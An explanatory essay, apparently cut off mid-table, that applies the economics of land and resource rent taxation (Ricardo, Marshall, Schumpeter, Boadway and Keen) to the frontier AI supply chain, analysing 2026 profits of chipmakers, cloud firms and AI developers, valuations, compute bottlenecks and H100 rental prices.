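# Economic rents from frontier AI: what land and oil teach about taxing and sharing them

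## What is an economic rent, and why tax it?

An economic rent is income above the minimum an owner would have needed to supply what earns it. British economists developed the idea for farmland in the early nineteenth century, and governments have since used it to tax building land, mines and oil fields. It now comes up in arguments about frontier AI (the most capable current models) and the companies that build and supply it. If much of the profit from these models is rent, a government could take a large share of it or distribute it to citizens without reducing the amount of AI the country has, but if most of the profit was needed to attract investment, the same tax would leave the country with less AI.

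*Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen, 2009) explains economic rent using a barrel of oil. The rent is the amount the seller receives above the minimum needed to bring the barrel to market. If the owner of a well would pump at any price above $25 a barrel, after counting all costs, and the market price is $70, the rent is $45.

"All costs" includes the cost of capital, which is awkward to measure. Investors will not put money into a well or a data centre unless they expect to earn at least as much as they could elsewhere at the same risk. That minimum is the normal return, and *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) bases its whole treatment of AI taxes on the distinction between normal return and rent. If the normal return is 10 per cent, a project that costs 100 and makes a profit of 30 has earned a normal return of 10 and a rent of 20.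 The company's accounts will show the profit of 30 without separating the two.

### Three plots of land

The everyday word "rent" is misleading because it covers more than economic rent. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), the English economist David Ricardo compared two adjoining farms of equal fertility, one with barns, drains and hedges and one without. The improved farm lets for more, and people call both payments rent. Ricardo used the term only for the payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". He counted the rest as a return on the capital invested in the improvements.

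To see where the true rent comes from, suppose three plots yield 100, 80 and 60 bushels of wheat, and each costs £60 to work, which covers wages, seed and the farmer's normal return. While the population is small and some of the best land is still free to take, farmers use only the best land, and competition holds the price of wheat at £0.60 a bushel. No landlord can charge rent for this land, because the farmer would move to a free plot next door. Then the population grows until the best land can't produce enough wheat. Nobody will farm the 80-bushel plot until its crop sells for £60, so the price has to reach £0.75 a bushel. When the country also needs the 60-bushel plot, the price has to reach £1.

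| Worst land in use | Price per bushel | Rent on the 100-bushel plot | Rent on the 80-bushel plot | Rent on the 60-bushel plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-bushel plot | £0.60 | £0 | idle | idle |
| 80-bushel plot | £0.75 | £15 | £0 | idle |
| 60-bushel plot | £1.00 | £40 | £20 | £0 |

The best plot is the same in the last row as in the first, and its owner has done nothing to earn the £40. It arises because wheat now has to come from worse land too, and the worst land in use sets the price. Economists call this a differential rent. (Ricardo's plots yielded 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn, for rents of 20, 10 and 0.) The £40 is rent whether the landlord collects it from a tenant or farms the plot himself, though in the second case he will probably call it profit.

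A tax on rent doesn't raise prices, because rent is a result of high prices and not their cause. In Ricardo's words, "a rent is paid because corn is high". If every landlord waived the rent, the 60-bushel plot would still cost £60 to work, so wheat would still sell for £1 a bushel. The only change would be that the farmers on the better plots were richer. Likewise, if a tax took £30 of the £40 rent, the plot that earns it would still grow wheat and the price of bread would stay the same, because the plot that sets the price has no rent to tax.

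Rents can also fall while output rises. Ricardo supposed four portions of capital that yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, with rents that total 60. An improvement in farming adds 25 quarters to each. The best three now produce 345 quarters and the country needs only 340, so the worst portion drops out of use and total rent falls to 30. Ricardo also wrote that machines would earn rent as land does if each year's new ones were less efficient than the old. Each generation of AI chips instead outperforms the last, so on differential rent alone, the owner of an old chip would earn a shrinking income. A shortage of chips of every age could still hold that income up, but through a different mechanism.

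### Rents from other sources

Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) uses an imaginary case to separate economic rent from ordinary returns on equipment. A few thousand stones harder than diamond fall from the sky in one place. They can cut anything, they never wear out, and nobody will ever find another. Their owners earn whatever industry will pay to use them. The cost of production does not directly affect that income, because nobody can produce more stones. A uniform tax on the stones falls wholly on the owners and does not change how the stones are used.

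Marshall then changed the example a little at a time. If the stones lie scattered about the country, people will search for them up to the point where the likely find is just worth the effort. If the stones are brittle, and anyone can fetch more from an inexhaustible store at a steady cost, they are ordinary equipment. The income from a stone then stays close to interest on what it cost, and the people who use the stones soon end up paying any tax on them. Marshall concluded in *On Rent* (1893) that land rent differs "in degree rather than in kind" from the income on anything else whose supply is fixed for the time being.

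Some income resembles rent only for the time being. Once a printer has bought a press, it is worth running as long as it earns more than its running costs. Marshall called the income above those costs a quasi-rent. But the printer would not have bought the press without expecting that income. Marshall used a tax on printing presses to show how the effects change over time. At first the tax looks harmless, because it takes part of what the presses earn without changing the amount of printing or its price. As presses wear out, printers will replace them only if new ones will earn a normal return after the tax, so eventually there are fewer presses, less printing and more expensive books.

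Innovation raises a similar difficulty. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *The Theory of Economic Development* (first published in 1911), described the first businesses to bring in power looms. Their costs are lower than everyone else's while cloth still sells at roughly the old price, and they keep the difference until imitators compete it away. For Schumpeter this profit was neither a land rent nor a return on capital. But if the new venture is a trust that no outsider can challenge, the founder's profit gives way to a permanent monopoly income, and the change may be hard to see from outside.

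| Kind of income | What it is | Example | Does supply shrink if the state taxes it away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential rent | The extra earned by a better plot, well or machine, because the worst one in use sets the price | The 100-bushel plot | No |
| Scarcity rent | Income from something whose total supply cannot grow to meet demand | A building site in the middle of a capital city | No |
| Monopoly rent | Income from keeping rivals out or output low | The only licensed ferry on a river | No, but output stays as low as the monopolist already held it |
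| Quasi-rent | Income that looks like rent once an investment is sunk, but that investors needed to expect beforehand | The earnings of a press the printer has already bought | Not at first; yes, as equipment wears out |
| Innovation rent | Temporary profit from being first with something new | The first mill with power looms | Existing looms keep running, but fewer people may attempt the next invention |
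| Normal return (not a rent) | What investors must expect before they will put money in | 10 per cent on a project, where similar risks pay 10 per cent | Yes |

The categories overlap. Marshall remarked that in a sense all rents are both scarcity rents and differential rents. He also pointed out that bad land does not create the rent on good land, though the three plots might suggest it does. If a flood destroyed the 60-bushel plot, farmers would have to work the other two harder, wheat would cost more, and rents would go up.

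### Why a tax on rent changes no decision

Suppose three projects cost 100 each and would make profits of 30, 14 and 10. Investors can earn 10 elsewhere, untaxed, so the rents are 20, 4 and 0. A 50 per cent tax on rent takes 10, 2 and 0, which leaves investors with 20, 12 and 10, and all three projects go ahead. A 50 per cent tax on the whole profit leaves 15, 7 and 5, so only the first project goes ahead.

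The profit tax raises more money in this example, 15 against 12, which may be part of its appeal to a finance ministry. But the rent tax could be raised to 90 per cent, where it would bring in 21.6, and all three projects would still be worth building. Boadway and Keen put the ceiling on the rate at just under 100 per cent.

The general reason is that a rent tax doesn't change which choice earns the owner the most. If a choice would earn a rent of R and the tax rate is t, the owner keeps (1 − t)R, which is largest when R is largest and positive whenever R is positive. The tax therefore doesn't affect whether the owner invests, how much they invest or what price they charge. The ferry monopolist will pay the tax but charge the same high fare as without it.

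All this depends on measuring the normal return correctly. Suppose the tax office sets it at 6 when investors need 10. It then calculates rents of 24, 8 and 4, and a 90 per cent tax on those leaves investors with 8.4, 6.8 and 6.4. None of the three projects goes ahead, not even the one with a true rent of 20. At a 50 per cent rate, the same mistake would stop only the third. So an error does the most harm at the high rates that make rent taxes attractive. Boadway and Keen name two costs that are easy to leave out: the premium investors want for bearing risk, and the part of shareholders' income that is pay for managerial skill.

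A well-measured rent tax still has a considerable advantage over the alternatives because it discourages nothing, while a tax on wages discourages work and a tax on the normal return discourages saving. The American writer Henry George, the idea's best-known advocate, proposed in 1879 to tax away the rent of land, and several oil-producing countries have applied the idea through resource rent taxes. Korinek and Lockwood expect rent taxes to matter more if AI takes over much of the work that people now do. Capital earns only about a third of output today, so governments gain little by separating its rents from its normal returns. They would gain much more if capital's share grew and revenue from wage taxes dried up.

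The efficiency argument for taxing rents does not establish who deserves the money. Boadway and Keen separate it from any legal or moral claim the state may have as owner of a resource. They add that a country has a further reason to tax rents that would otherwise go to foreigners, which is relevant to any country that buys its AI from abroad.

### Before the investment and after it

If ten firms each spend 20 competing for a single prize worth 300, the winner makes a profit of 280 and the other nine lose 20 each (ignoring interest). Judged after the race, or ex post, there seems to be a rent of 280 to tax, because the winner has already spent its money and would carry on for much less. Judged before anyone knows who will win, or ex ante, the ten firms together spend 200 to get 300, so the rent is only 100, or 10 a firm.

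Suppose the state now taxes the winner's profit at 50 per cent and gives the losers nothing. The winner pays 140 and keeps 140. A firm thinking of entering has one chance in ten of making 140 and nine in ten of losing 20, for an average loss of 4. Taxing half of what looked like a windfall has made entry a losing bet. The state can take at most 100 from the winner, a rate of about 36 per cent, without causing entrants to lose money on average.

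Refunds would solve the problem. If the state also bears half of each loser's loss, it collects 140, pays out 90 and keeps 50, which is half of the true rent. Each firm's expected gain drops from 10 to 5 but stays above zero, as it would at any rate below 100 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood accept that the theory requires this equal treatment of gains and losses, but say that it is hard to carry out. They also note that most investors want to be paid for taking risks. The example ignores this, so part of the 100 may be a normal return on risk.

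Boadway and Keen give a parallel example from oil and mining. A search costs $10 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million. If the government let the successful firm deduct its search costs and then took the remaining $150 million, firms would stop searching. The government can take at most $60 million without discouraging the search. The firm then makes $90 million one time in ten, which just offsets losing $10 million each of the other nine times.

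The winner's accounts can be even more misleading than this. An expected gain of 10 would attract more entrants. If the prize stays at 300 and everyone has an equal chance, firms will keep joining until there are fifteen, who together spend 300 to win 300. The winner still reports a profit of 280, but the ex ante rent is zero. To tell the two situations apart, one has to count the losers, many of whom will have gone out of business. An unrefunded 50 per cent tax would cut the field from fifteen firms to eight. Society loses if the other seven would have made a discovery more likely or faster, but it may be no worse off if they would only have repeated one another's work.

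Governments are always tempted to judge ex post. They have reason to promise low taxes before an investment and to raise them once the money is sunk. Boadway and Keen stress that even a wholly benevolent government would face this change in incentives. As examples of especially strong pressure, they cite Zambia, Ecuador and Venezuela in 2008, when resource prices were high. Investors can anticipate the tax increase and may decide not to invest, which economists call the hold-up problem.

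Not every large innovation profit, though, was needed to bring about the innovation. Schumpeter, arguably the leading theorist of entrepreneurship, wrote that in very many cases smaller profits would have had the same result, and he noticed that salaried managers often do the entrepreneur's job for far less. He still defended big profits, arguing in *Can Capitalism Survive?* (part of a 1942 book) that a few "spectacular prizes" drive on a large majority of businessmen who earn little or lose money, because they overrate their chances of doing as well. If he was right, the averages in the ten-firm example understate the pull of the 300, and cutting the top prize might discourage more people than the arithmetic implies. He didn't measure how large the prize has to be.

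Economists disagree about how far the argument for taxing rents extends beyond land. Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, in *Taxation of Economic Rents* (2020), reviewed the neoclassical literature on each type of rent and concluded that the argument applies mainly to land. Some other rents are symptoms of inefficiency, which governments should reduce, and others reward investment and deserve support. Korinek and Lockwood also include monopoly rents, broadcasting spectrum and unique datasets. Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis, in *Mapping modern economic rents* (2023), try to separate "good" rents, which drive innovation and growth, from "bad" ones, which bring stagnation and inequality. Followers of Henry George want to tax rents, but *Portal: The Rent Frontier*, a page on a Georgist wiki, acknowledges that the question "is it really a rent?" becomes more contested the further one moves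 from land, and that innovation profits are largely quasi-rents, which are themselves the incentive to innovate.

### The AI supply chain

Boadway and Keen observe that in a competitive market, rents can arise only where some factor of production is in fixed supply. Otherwise new firms enter, prices fall and the surplus disappears. Finding rent in AI therefore means identifying what newcomers cannot get, which could be in any of five layers of the industry.

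The AI supply chain starts with chip equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Nvidia designs AI processors, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install the chips in data centres and rent out their use. The data centres also need land and a lot of electricity. The industry calls this combination of chips, memory, data centres and power "compute". AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use compute to train models and then to run them for customers. Application companies build products on top of the models, such as a tool for programmers or a service that searches case law.

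Much of what one layer earns is a cost to the layer above it, so the company that customers pay may not be the one that keeps the rent. The tenant on Ricardo's best plot grows 100 bushels but makes only a normal return, because the landlord takes the £40 rent. An AI developer with heavy losses could be in the tenant's position, with the rent from its models going to a cloud company or a chip designer. It could also be spending ahead of its revenue. In Schumpeter's account of the power loom, workshops that built looms to order only covered their costs, and the profit went to whoever introduced the machine. A company such as Google, which designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, can earn a rent in one department and use it up in another, with no outside price to show where it arose.

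## Who is earning the profits from AI today?

Most of the profit from AI currently goes to the companies that make chips and memory. The developers are somewhere between breaking even and losing a great deal of money. The table covers July to September 2026, except for Nvidia, whose quarter ended on 25 October.

| Company | What it sells | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) | Operating margin |
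|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI processors | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | about 79 | 62.8 | 80% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 46.7 | about 27 | 59% |
| Anthropic | AI models | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |
| OpenAI | AI models | 10.0 | −10.9, before pay in shares | −109% |

Operating profit is a company's sales minus the costs of running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of its investments. It is a steadier guide than net profit. SK Hynix's net profit fell 58 per cent from the previous quarter in the same three months that its operating profit set a record, according to Telecompaper's *SK Hynix posts record operating profit on AI demand*. Adding up the revenue column would count some money twice, because Nvidia buys from both TSMC and SK Hynix. Those two also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so part of their profit does not come from AI.

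### Chips and memory

Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods) was 74.8 per cent. Out of every $100 customers paid, about $25 went on making the product, $8 went on research, sales and administration, and $67 was operating profit. Net income, after tax and other items, was $65.3 billion.

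SK Hynix's profit has grown even faster. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that revenue rose 328 per cent over the year and operating profit rose 632 per cent. These rates imply that revenue grew from about 24 trillion won to 105 trillion, while costs grew only from about 13 trillion to 21 trillion. Selling more memory at the old prices could not have done that. Some of the gain came from a shift towards more valuable products, but much of it must have come from higher prices, which is how a scarcity rent would appear in a company's accounts. However, memory makers also have years of losses, and investors need good years to make up for them, so part of this profit may be a delayed normal return.

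TSMC had an operating margin of 58.7 per cent on revenue of $46.72 billion, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026).

### The clouds

AI profits are harder to measure in the cloud layer, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google also earn money from shopping, software and advertising, and much of the computing they rent out has no connection with AI. The return on a single project is easier to estimate. In *AI Value Capture*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimate that a specialist AI cloud company earns about 15.6 per cent a year if it installs a recent Nvidia system and rents it out for five years. They treat that as roughly the minimum return at which such companies will build. If so, a new project earns a normal return and hardly any rent, like the tenant on Ricardo's best plot. Owners of older chips have done better.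 The price of a one-year contract for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 40 per cent between October 2025 and spring 2026.

The cloud companies are also paying for their chips with borrowed money. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Bank for International Settlements finding that AI investment by the five largest cloud companies was outrunning their earnings and free cash flow. The five issued $121 billion of debt in 2025, four times their recent annual average. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, ended its 2026 financial year with negative cash flow of $23.7 billion and nearly $130 billion of debt. It is building largely to serve a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, so its future profit depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

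Some cloud companies also own stakes in their customers. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to an Amazon filing cited in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon has received none of that gain in cash, but if Anthropic later earns large rents, Amazon would own part of them through its shares.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

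OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss widened from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) and by other reporters. Revenue therefore covered a little under half of the company's third-quarter spending. The adjusted loss leaves out pay in shares, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion. Staff would presumably want cash if they did not get shares, so the real loss for the quarter was probably closer to $13.5 billion.

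Anthropic's figures come from the prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its margin, excluding the donations and pay in shares, was 15 per cent, down from 19. Based on figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*, compute and infrastructure took 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent a quarter earlier.

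The short-term compute is an example of rent moving up the supply chain. Anthropic told investors that it "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. If a long contract would have cost a third less, Anthropic paid a premium of about $1.7 billion to suppliers with spare chips to lease that summer. Without that premium, its operating loss would have been a profit of $1.1 billion.

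Long contracts settle in advance who gets this kind of rent. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, with half due before 2031 and almost all the rest by 2045. Where it has fixed a price, Anthropic keeps the difference if compute later becomes more expensive, like a farmer who signed a long lease before the price of wheat rose, while its suppliers gain if compute becomes cheaper.

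A company's net loss can mislead anyone looking for rents. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, yet its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. Most of the loss came from notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules record that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, described the first $80 billion of the loss as the stock going up.

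OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) notes that Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels. If a customer pays a cloud company 100 for a model and the cloud company keeps 20, the first method gives revenue of 100 and a cost of 20, and the second gives revenue of 80. The profit is the same, but the margin looks smaller under the first method.

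### Are customers paying for this, or investors?

In August 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared operating margins across the supply chain. Rogelberg reports that silicon and equipment companies had a margin of 41 per cent, while companies making models and applications had a margin of minus 59 per cent. Slok concluded that the profits of the boom were "funded by investors rather than earned from customers". On this view Nvidia's margin is real, but much of the money behind it comes from people who bought shares in loss-making developers, and that money will stop if they lose patience.

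In May, Nishball and colleagues had argued almost the opposite, estimating that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (running finished models for customers) had risen from 38 per cent to over 70 per cent within months. They attributed the rise mostly to lower costs. Nvidia's best current system produced about 17 times as much output as an H100 but cost only about 70 per cent more to own and run, so each unit of output cost about a tenth as much. Better software reduced costs further, and customers were moving to more expensive models because these could now do long tasks on their own. The gain went to developers because Nvidia and TSMC had barely raised their prices.

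Nishball and colleagues estimated how much Nvidia was leaving to others. A cloud company needs about $4.92 an hour to earn its usual return on each chip in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system. A customer who trains models could pay up to $12.25 an hour before the previous generation became the better buy. The $7.33 difference is a surplus for Nvidia, the clouds, the developers and their customers to divide, and Nvidia could take more of it by raising its prices. They suggest that Nvidia holds back because it fears competition regulators and does not want to push customers towards rival chips. Some of the surplus also reaches users and never appears as anyone's profit. SemiAnalysis was spending up to $10.95 million a year, on an annualized basis, on Anthropic's model Claude, and its analysts wrote that they would gladly pay much more for a faster version.

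The results since May have mostly favoured the suppliers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while more expensive compute reduced its margin. Over roughly the same period, Nvidia's quarterly operating profit rose by $13.8 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire revenue.

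Slok's account fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so its investors had paid for very little of Nvidia's profit. The two developers together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, less than a quarter of Nvidia's sales, so much of the money for chips has to come from elsewhere, including the clouds' other businesses and their borrowing. The spending may still be sound, because a chip bought this autumn should earn money for several years.

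The two sets of margins also measure different things. An inference margin leaves out the cost of training the next model, even though a developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell. Estimates vary even for running costs alone. PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's gross margin in the second quarter at about 44 per cent.

### Accounting profit and economic profit

None of these margins measures rent. Suppose a developer has revenue of 50, pays 28 to run its models and spends 15 on training new ones. Its accounts show a profit of 7. But investors have put 60 into the company and, given the risk, need a return of 15 per cent, which is 9. The company is 2 short of that normal return, so its economic profit is minus 2.

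| Measure | Calculation | Result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on running the models | 50 − 28 | 22 | 44% |
| Accounting profit | 50 − 28 − 15 | 7 | 14% |
| Economic profit | 50 − 28 − 15 − 9 | −2 | −4% |

The inference margins that impressed SemiAnalysis correspond to the first line. The 7 is a quasi-rent, like the earnings of Marshall's printing press. Taxing it would therefore not close the company this year, but it would make the next 60 hard to raise.

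The figure of minus 2 assumes that the 15 spent on new training exactly replaces the value that older models lose each year. If older models lose only 10, the company's assets gain 5 in value over the year, and its economic profit is 3. If they lose 30, its economic profit is minus 17. Analysts at the Nordic bank Nordea, who doubt that developers will earn lasting excess margins, think frontier models lose their value within months, which would put most developers nearer the lower end of that range.

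The same test gives a very different result for Nvidia. Its operating profit is $77.5 billion a quarter, or $310 billion a year, which would be a normal 15 per cent return on about $2.1 trillion of past investment. Nvidia spends $9.2 billion a quarter on research, sales and administration, and at that rate it would need 56 years to spend $2.1 trillion. Most of its profit is therefore in excess of a normal return on what it has invested. The ex ante rent must be smaller, because other chip companies tried the same thing and failed.

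### How long a chip goes on earning

One year more or less of useful chip life can determine whether a company that owns chips earns any rent. To earn 15.6 per cent a year over five years, a cloud company that spends 100 on chips has to collect about 30 a year after running costs (ignoring customers' prepayments and any resale value). The table keeps that yearly income the same and changes only how many years the chips last.

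| Years of useful life | Total income | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91 | Negative |
| 4 | 121 | 8% |
| 5 | 151 | 15.6% |
| 6 | 182 | 20% |

If investors need 15 per cent, the chips earn a rent if they last six years, almost none if they last five, and are a bad investment if they last four. Nobody knows how long they will last when the company draws up its accounts, so its accountants have to choose a figure. Spreading the chips' cost of 100 over six years gives a yearly profit of about 14, while spreading it over four gives about 5 from the same cash income.

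The rise in H100 prices supports the longer estimates of a chip's useful life, at least for now. But if each unit of output costs a tenth as much on the newest system, an H100 is worth renting only while customers can't get enough new chips. Once they can, the income from an H100 could fall quickly.

Depreciation also affects when companies report profits. Suppose a chip designer sells chips for 100 that cost 25 to make. It reports a profit of 75 immediately, while the buyer spreads its cost over five years at 20 a year. Even if the chips never earn anything, the two companies together report a profit of 55 in the first year, followed by losses of 20 in each of the next four. Over the five years they lose 25, which is what the chips cost to make. While purchases keep growing, the early profits outweigh the later losses, so the industry can look more profitable than it is. This gives some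 support to Slok's warning, even though cloud companies are paying as well as the developers' investors.

### What a trillion-dollar valuation means

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the company's valuation as about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). These valuations reflect the profits investors expect in the future. If investors require a return of 12 per cent a year and expect a company's payouts to grow by 4 per cent a year for ever, they will pay 12.5 times next year's payout. On those assumptions, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies a payout of $120 billion next year, whereas Anthropic made an operating loss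 of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

A company's valuation gives some evidence of expected rents. Investments that earn only a normal return are worth what they cost, so when a company's price is far above the money investors have put in, buyers must expect it to earn more than a normal return. Anthropic's price exceeds the money invested in it, including the proceeds of the share sale, by more than $1 trillion. Some of that gap belongs to employees who took part of their pay in shares, and some rewards early investors for taking a risk that could easily have gone wrong.

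Those expectations are fragile. PitchBook calculated that even the $965 billion valuation required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the latest quarterly rate, with gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent. If the margin stayed below 35 per cent, the company would be worth 70 to 81 per cent less. Estimates of the company's value have also changed quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reports that some had suggested $2 trillion only weeks earlier, and SemiAnalysis had called $6 trillion a base-case possibility.

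A high share price doesn't mean that large rents are likely, either. A company with a one in ten chance of being worth $15 trillion, and otherwise worth nothing, has the same average value as a company certain to be worth $1.5 trillion. A government planning its budget would care a good deal about the difference, but it can't tell the two apart from the share price alone.

The price also affects who would pay a tax on the rent. If Ricardo's best plot earns £40 a year and investors require a 10 per cent return, it sells for £400, and the buyer makes only a normal return. An unexpected tax on the £40 would then fall on the buyer, while the previous owner kept the £400. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 is in much the same position. If the company earns the rents they expected, they will make a normal return, and a new tax on those rents would push their return below normal.

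## Is computing power scarce in the way land is?

Compute is scarce at the moment, but people can make more of it, which they can't do with land. How much rent its owners earn, and for how long, depends on how much and how quickly supply grows when the price rises. If rents in central London doubled, there would still be no more land there in fifty years, whereas if the price of renting an AI chip doubled, there would be hardly any more chips next month but perhaps many more in three years. The income from a chip is therefore like land rent over a few months, but closer to the income from Marshall's printing press over a decade.

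Supply is already growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to late July 2026, according to a company filing cited in IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu prices*. It rose 21 per cent to $107.6 billion in the next quarter. If Nvidia was still holding its prices down, as it was in the spring, most of that rise came from selling more and better chips. Shortages have persisted because demand has grown even faster.

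### The five bottlenecks

A working AI data centre needs advanced wafers, fast memory, packaging, a grid connection and a finished building. The times in the table are rough and assume somebody has already decided to pay.

| Input | Time to add capacity | Who earns the rent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3 to 5 years for a new factory | TSMC and Nvidia |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2 to 3 years for a new factory, less to convert an old line | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
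| Packaging | 1 to 2 years | TSMC, and chip designers that reserved capacity early |
| Grid connection | 4 to 8 years where it needs a new transmission line | Owners of sites that already have one, and makers of gas turbines |
| Data-centre building | 2 to 3 years once there is power | Owners of finished data centres |

Wafers are the silicon discs on which factories print chips. The shortage in 2026 has been worst for wafers made with N3, one of TSMC's most advanced production processes. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite SemiAnalysis figures showing that AI processors used 9 per cent of N3 output in 2025, with forecasts of 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. Much of the recent growth in AI chips has therefore come from taking wafers away from phones and other devices, as a farmer might plough up pasture to grow wheat. This can't go on for long,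 because going from 9 to 60 per cent multiplies the supply of AI chips almost seven times, but going from 90 to 100 per cent adds only a ninth. After that, growth has to come from new factories or better chips, and even large subsidies don't ensure that factories open on time. Intel's plant in Ohio was due to open in 2025, and the company now expects 2030 or 2031.

High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, now makes up 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of building an AI processor, up from under 20 per cent two generations earlier, according to an investment website cited by IntuitionLabs. Memory companies can make more of it by switching production lines from ordinary memory, but then ordinary memory runs short too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimated that in early 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four and five times their level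 a year earlier. Higher memory prices at first made the chip shortage worse. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies responded by delaying or abandoning new data centres.

Packaging, which joins the processor and its memory on one base, is the least like land of the five. It was the main bottleneck in the chip shortage of 2023, but TSMC set out to roughly double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025.

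Power is the slowest input to expand. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating their own electricity, but the gas turbines they need have also become more expensive, as SemiAnalysis notes. Former bitcoin miners such as IREN are probably the owners who most resemble Ricardo's landlords. They acquired large grid connections to mine bitcoin, and AI companies now pay well to use them.

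### Three generations of chips

Suppose three generations of chips are in use. The newest can produce a million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for $1, the middle generation for $2 and the oldest for $3. Each generation can produce 10 million tokens a minute, and customers want 30 million. Meeting that demand requires the oldest chips, so the price per million tokens is $3. Owners therefore earn rents of $2, $1 and $0 per million tokens on the three generations, or $30 a minute in total.

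Then more of the newest chips arrive, enough for another 10 million tokens a minute. Demand stays the same, so nobody needs the oldest chips and the price falls to $2. The owners of the first 30 million tokens of capacity now earn $10 a minute in rent, two-thirds less than before. The new chips earn another $10. If a second batch of the same size arrives, the newest chips can meet all the demand, the price falls to $1 and the rent disappears.

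| Situation | Price per million tokens | Rent on newest chips | Rent on middle chips | Rent on oldest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three generations needed | $3 | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| Oldest no longer needed | $2 | $1 | $0 | idle |
| Newest chips meet all demand | $1 | $0 | idle | idle |
| Demand exceeds all capacity | $5 | $4 | $3 | $2 |

In the last row, the shortage is so severe that even the worst chips earn a rent. The price has to rise until some customers stop buying, which in this example happens at $5.

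Ricardo's farmers had to move on to worse land because nobody could make more of the best land, but investors can add more of the best chips. If the $1 cost of the newest chips includes a normal return on their purchase price, then it pays to buy more of them at any price above $1, and the rents last only until factories meet the demand. For the older chips, $2 and $3 are only the running costs, because their owners have already paid for them. Anything those chips earn above their running costs is a quasi-rent, and a company that bought the middle generation last year may have been counting on that income.

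If Nvidia raised the price of its newest chips until their full cost reached $3 per million tokens, the $2 would go to Nvidia instead of the cloud companies.

Real chips can't be ranked so neatly, because the best chip depends on the job. SemiAnalysis found that the newest systems were best for running very large models, while an H100 could still be the best value for training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, keep older chips useful for longer. Its calculations use rental prices, though, which already include the economic rent. Ricardo's tenants, too, would find good and bad land equally cheap to farm after paying the landlord's rent.

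### What the price of an H100 shows

The H100 is the best chip for testing this because its rental price records go back to 2023, but the published prices conflict. The figures below come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and are in dollars per chip per hour.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contracts, middle half of prices |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | none | 2.70–3.40 |
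| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| October to December 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

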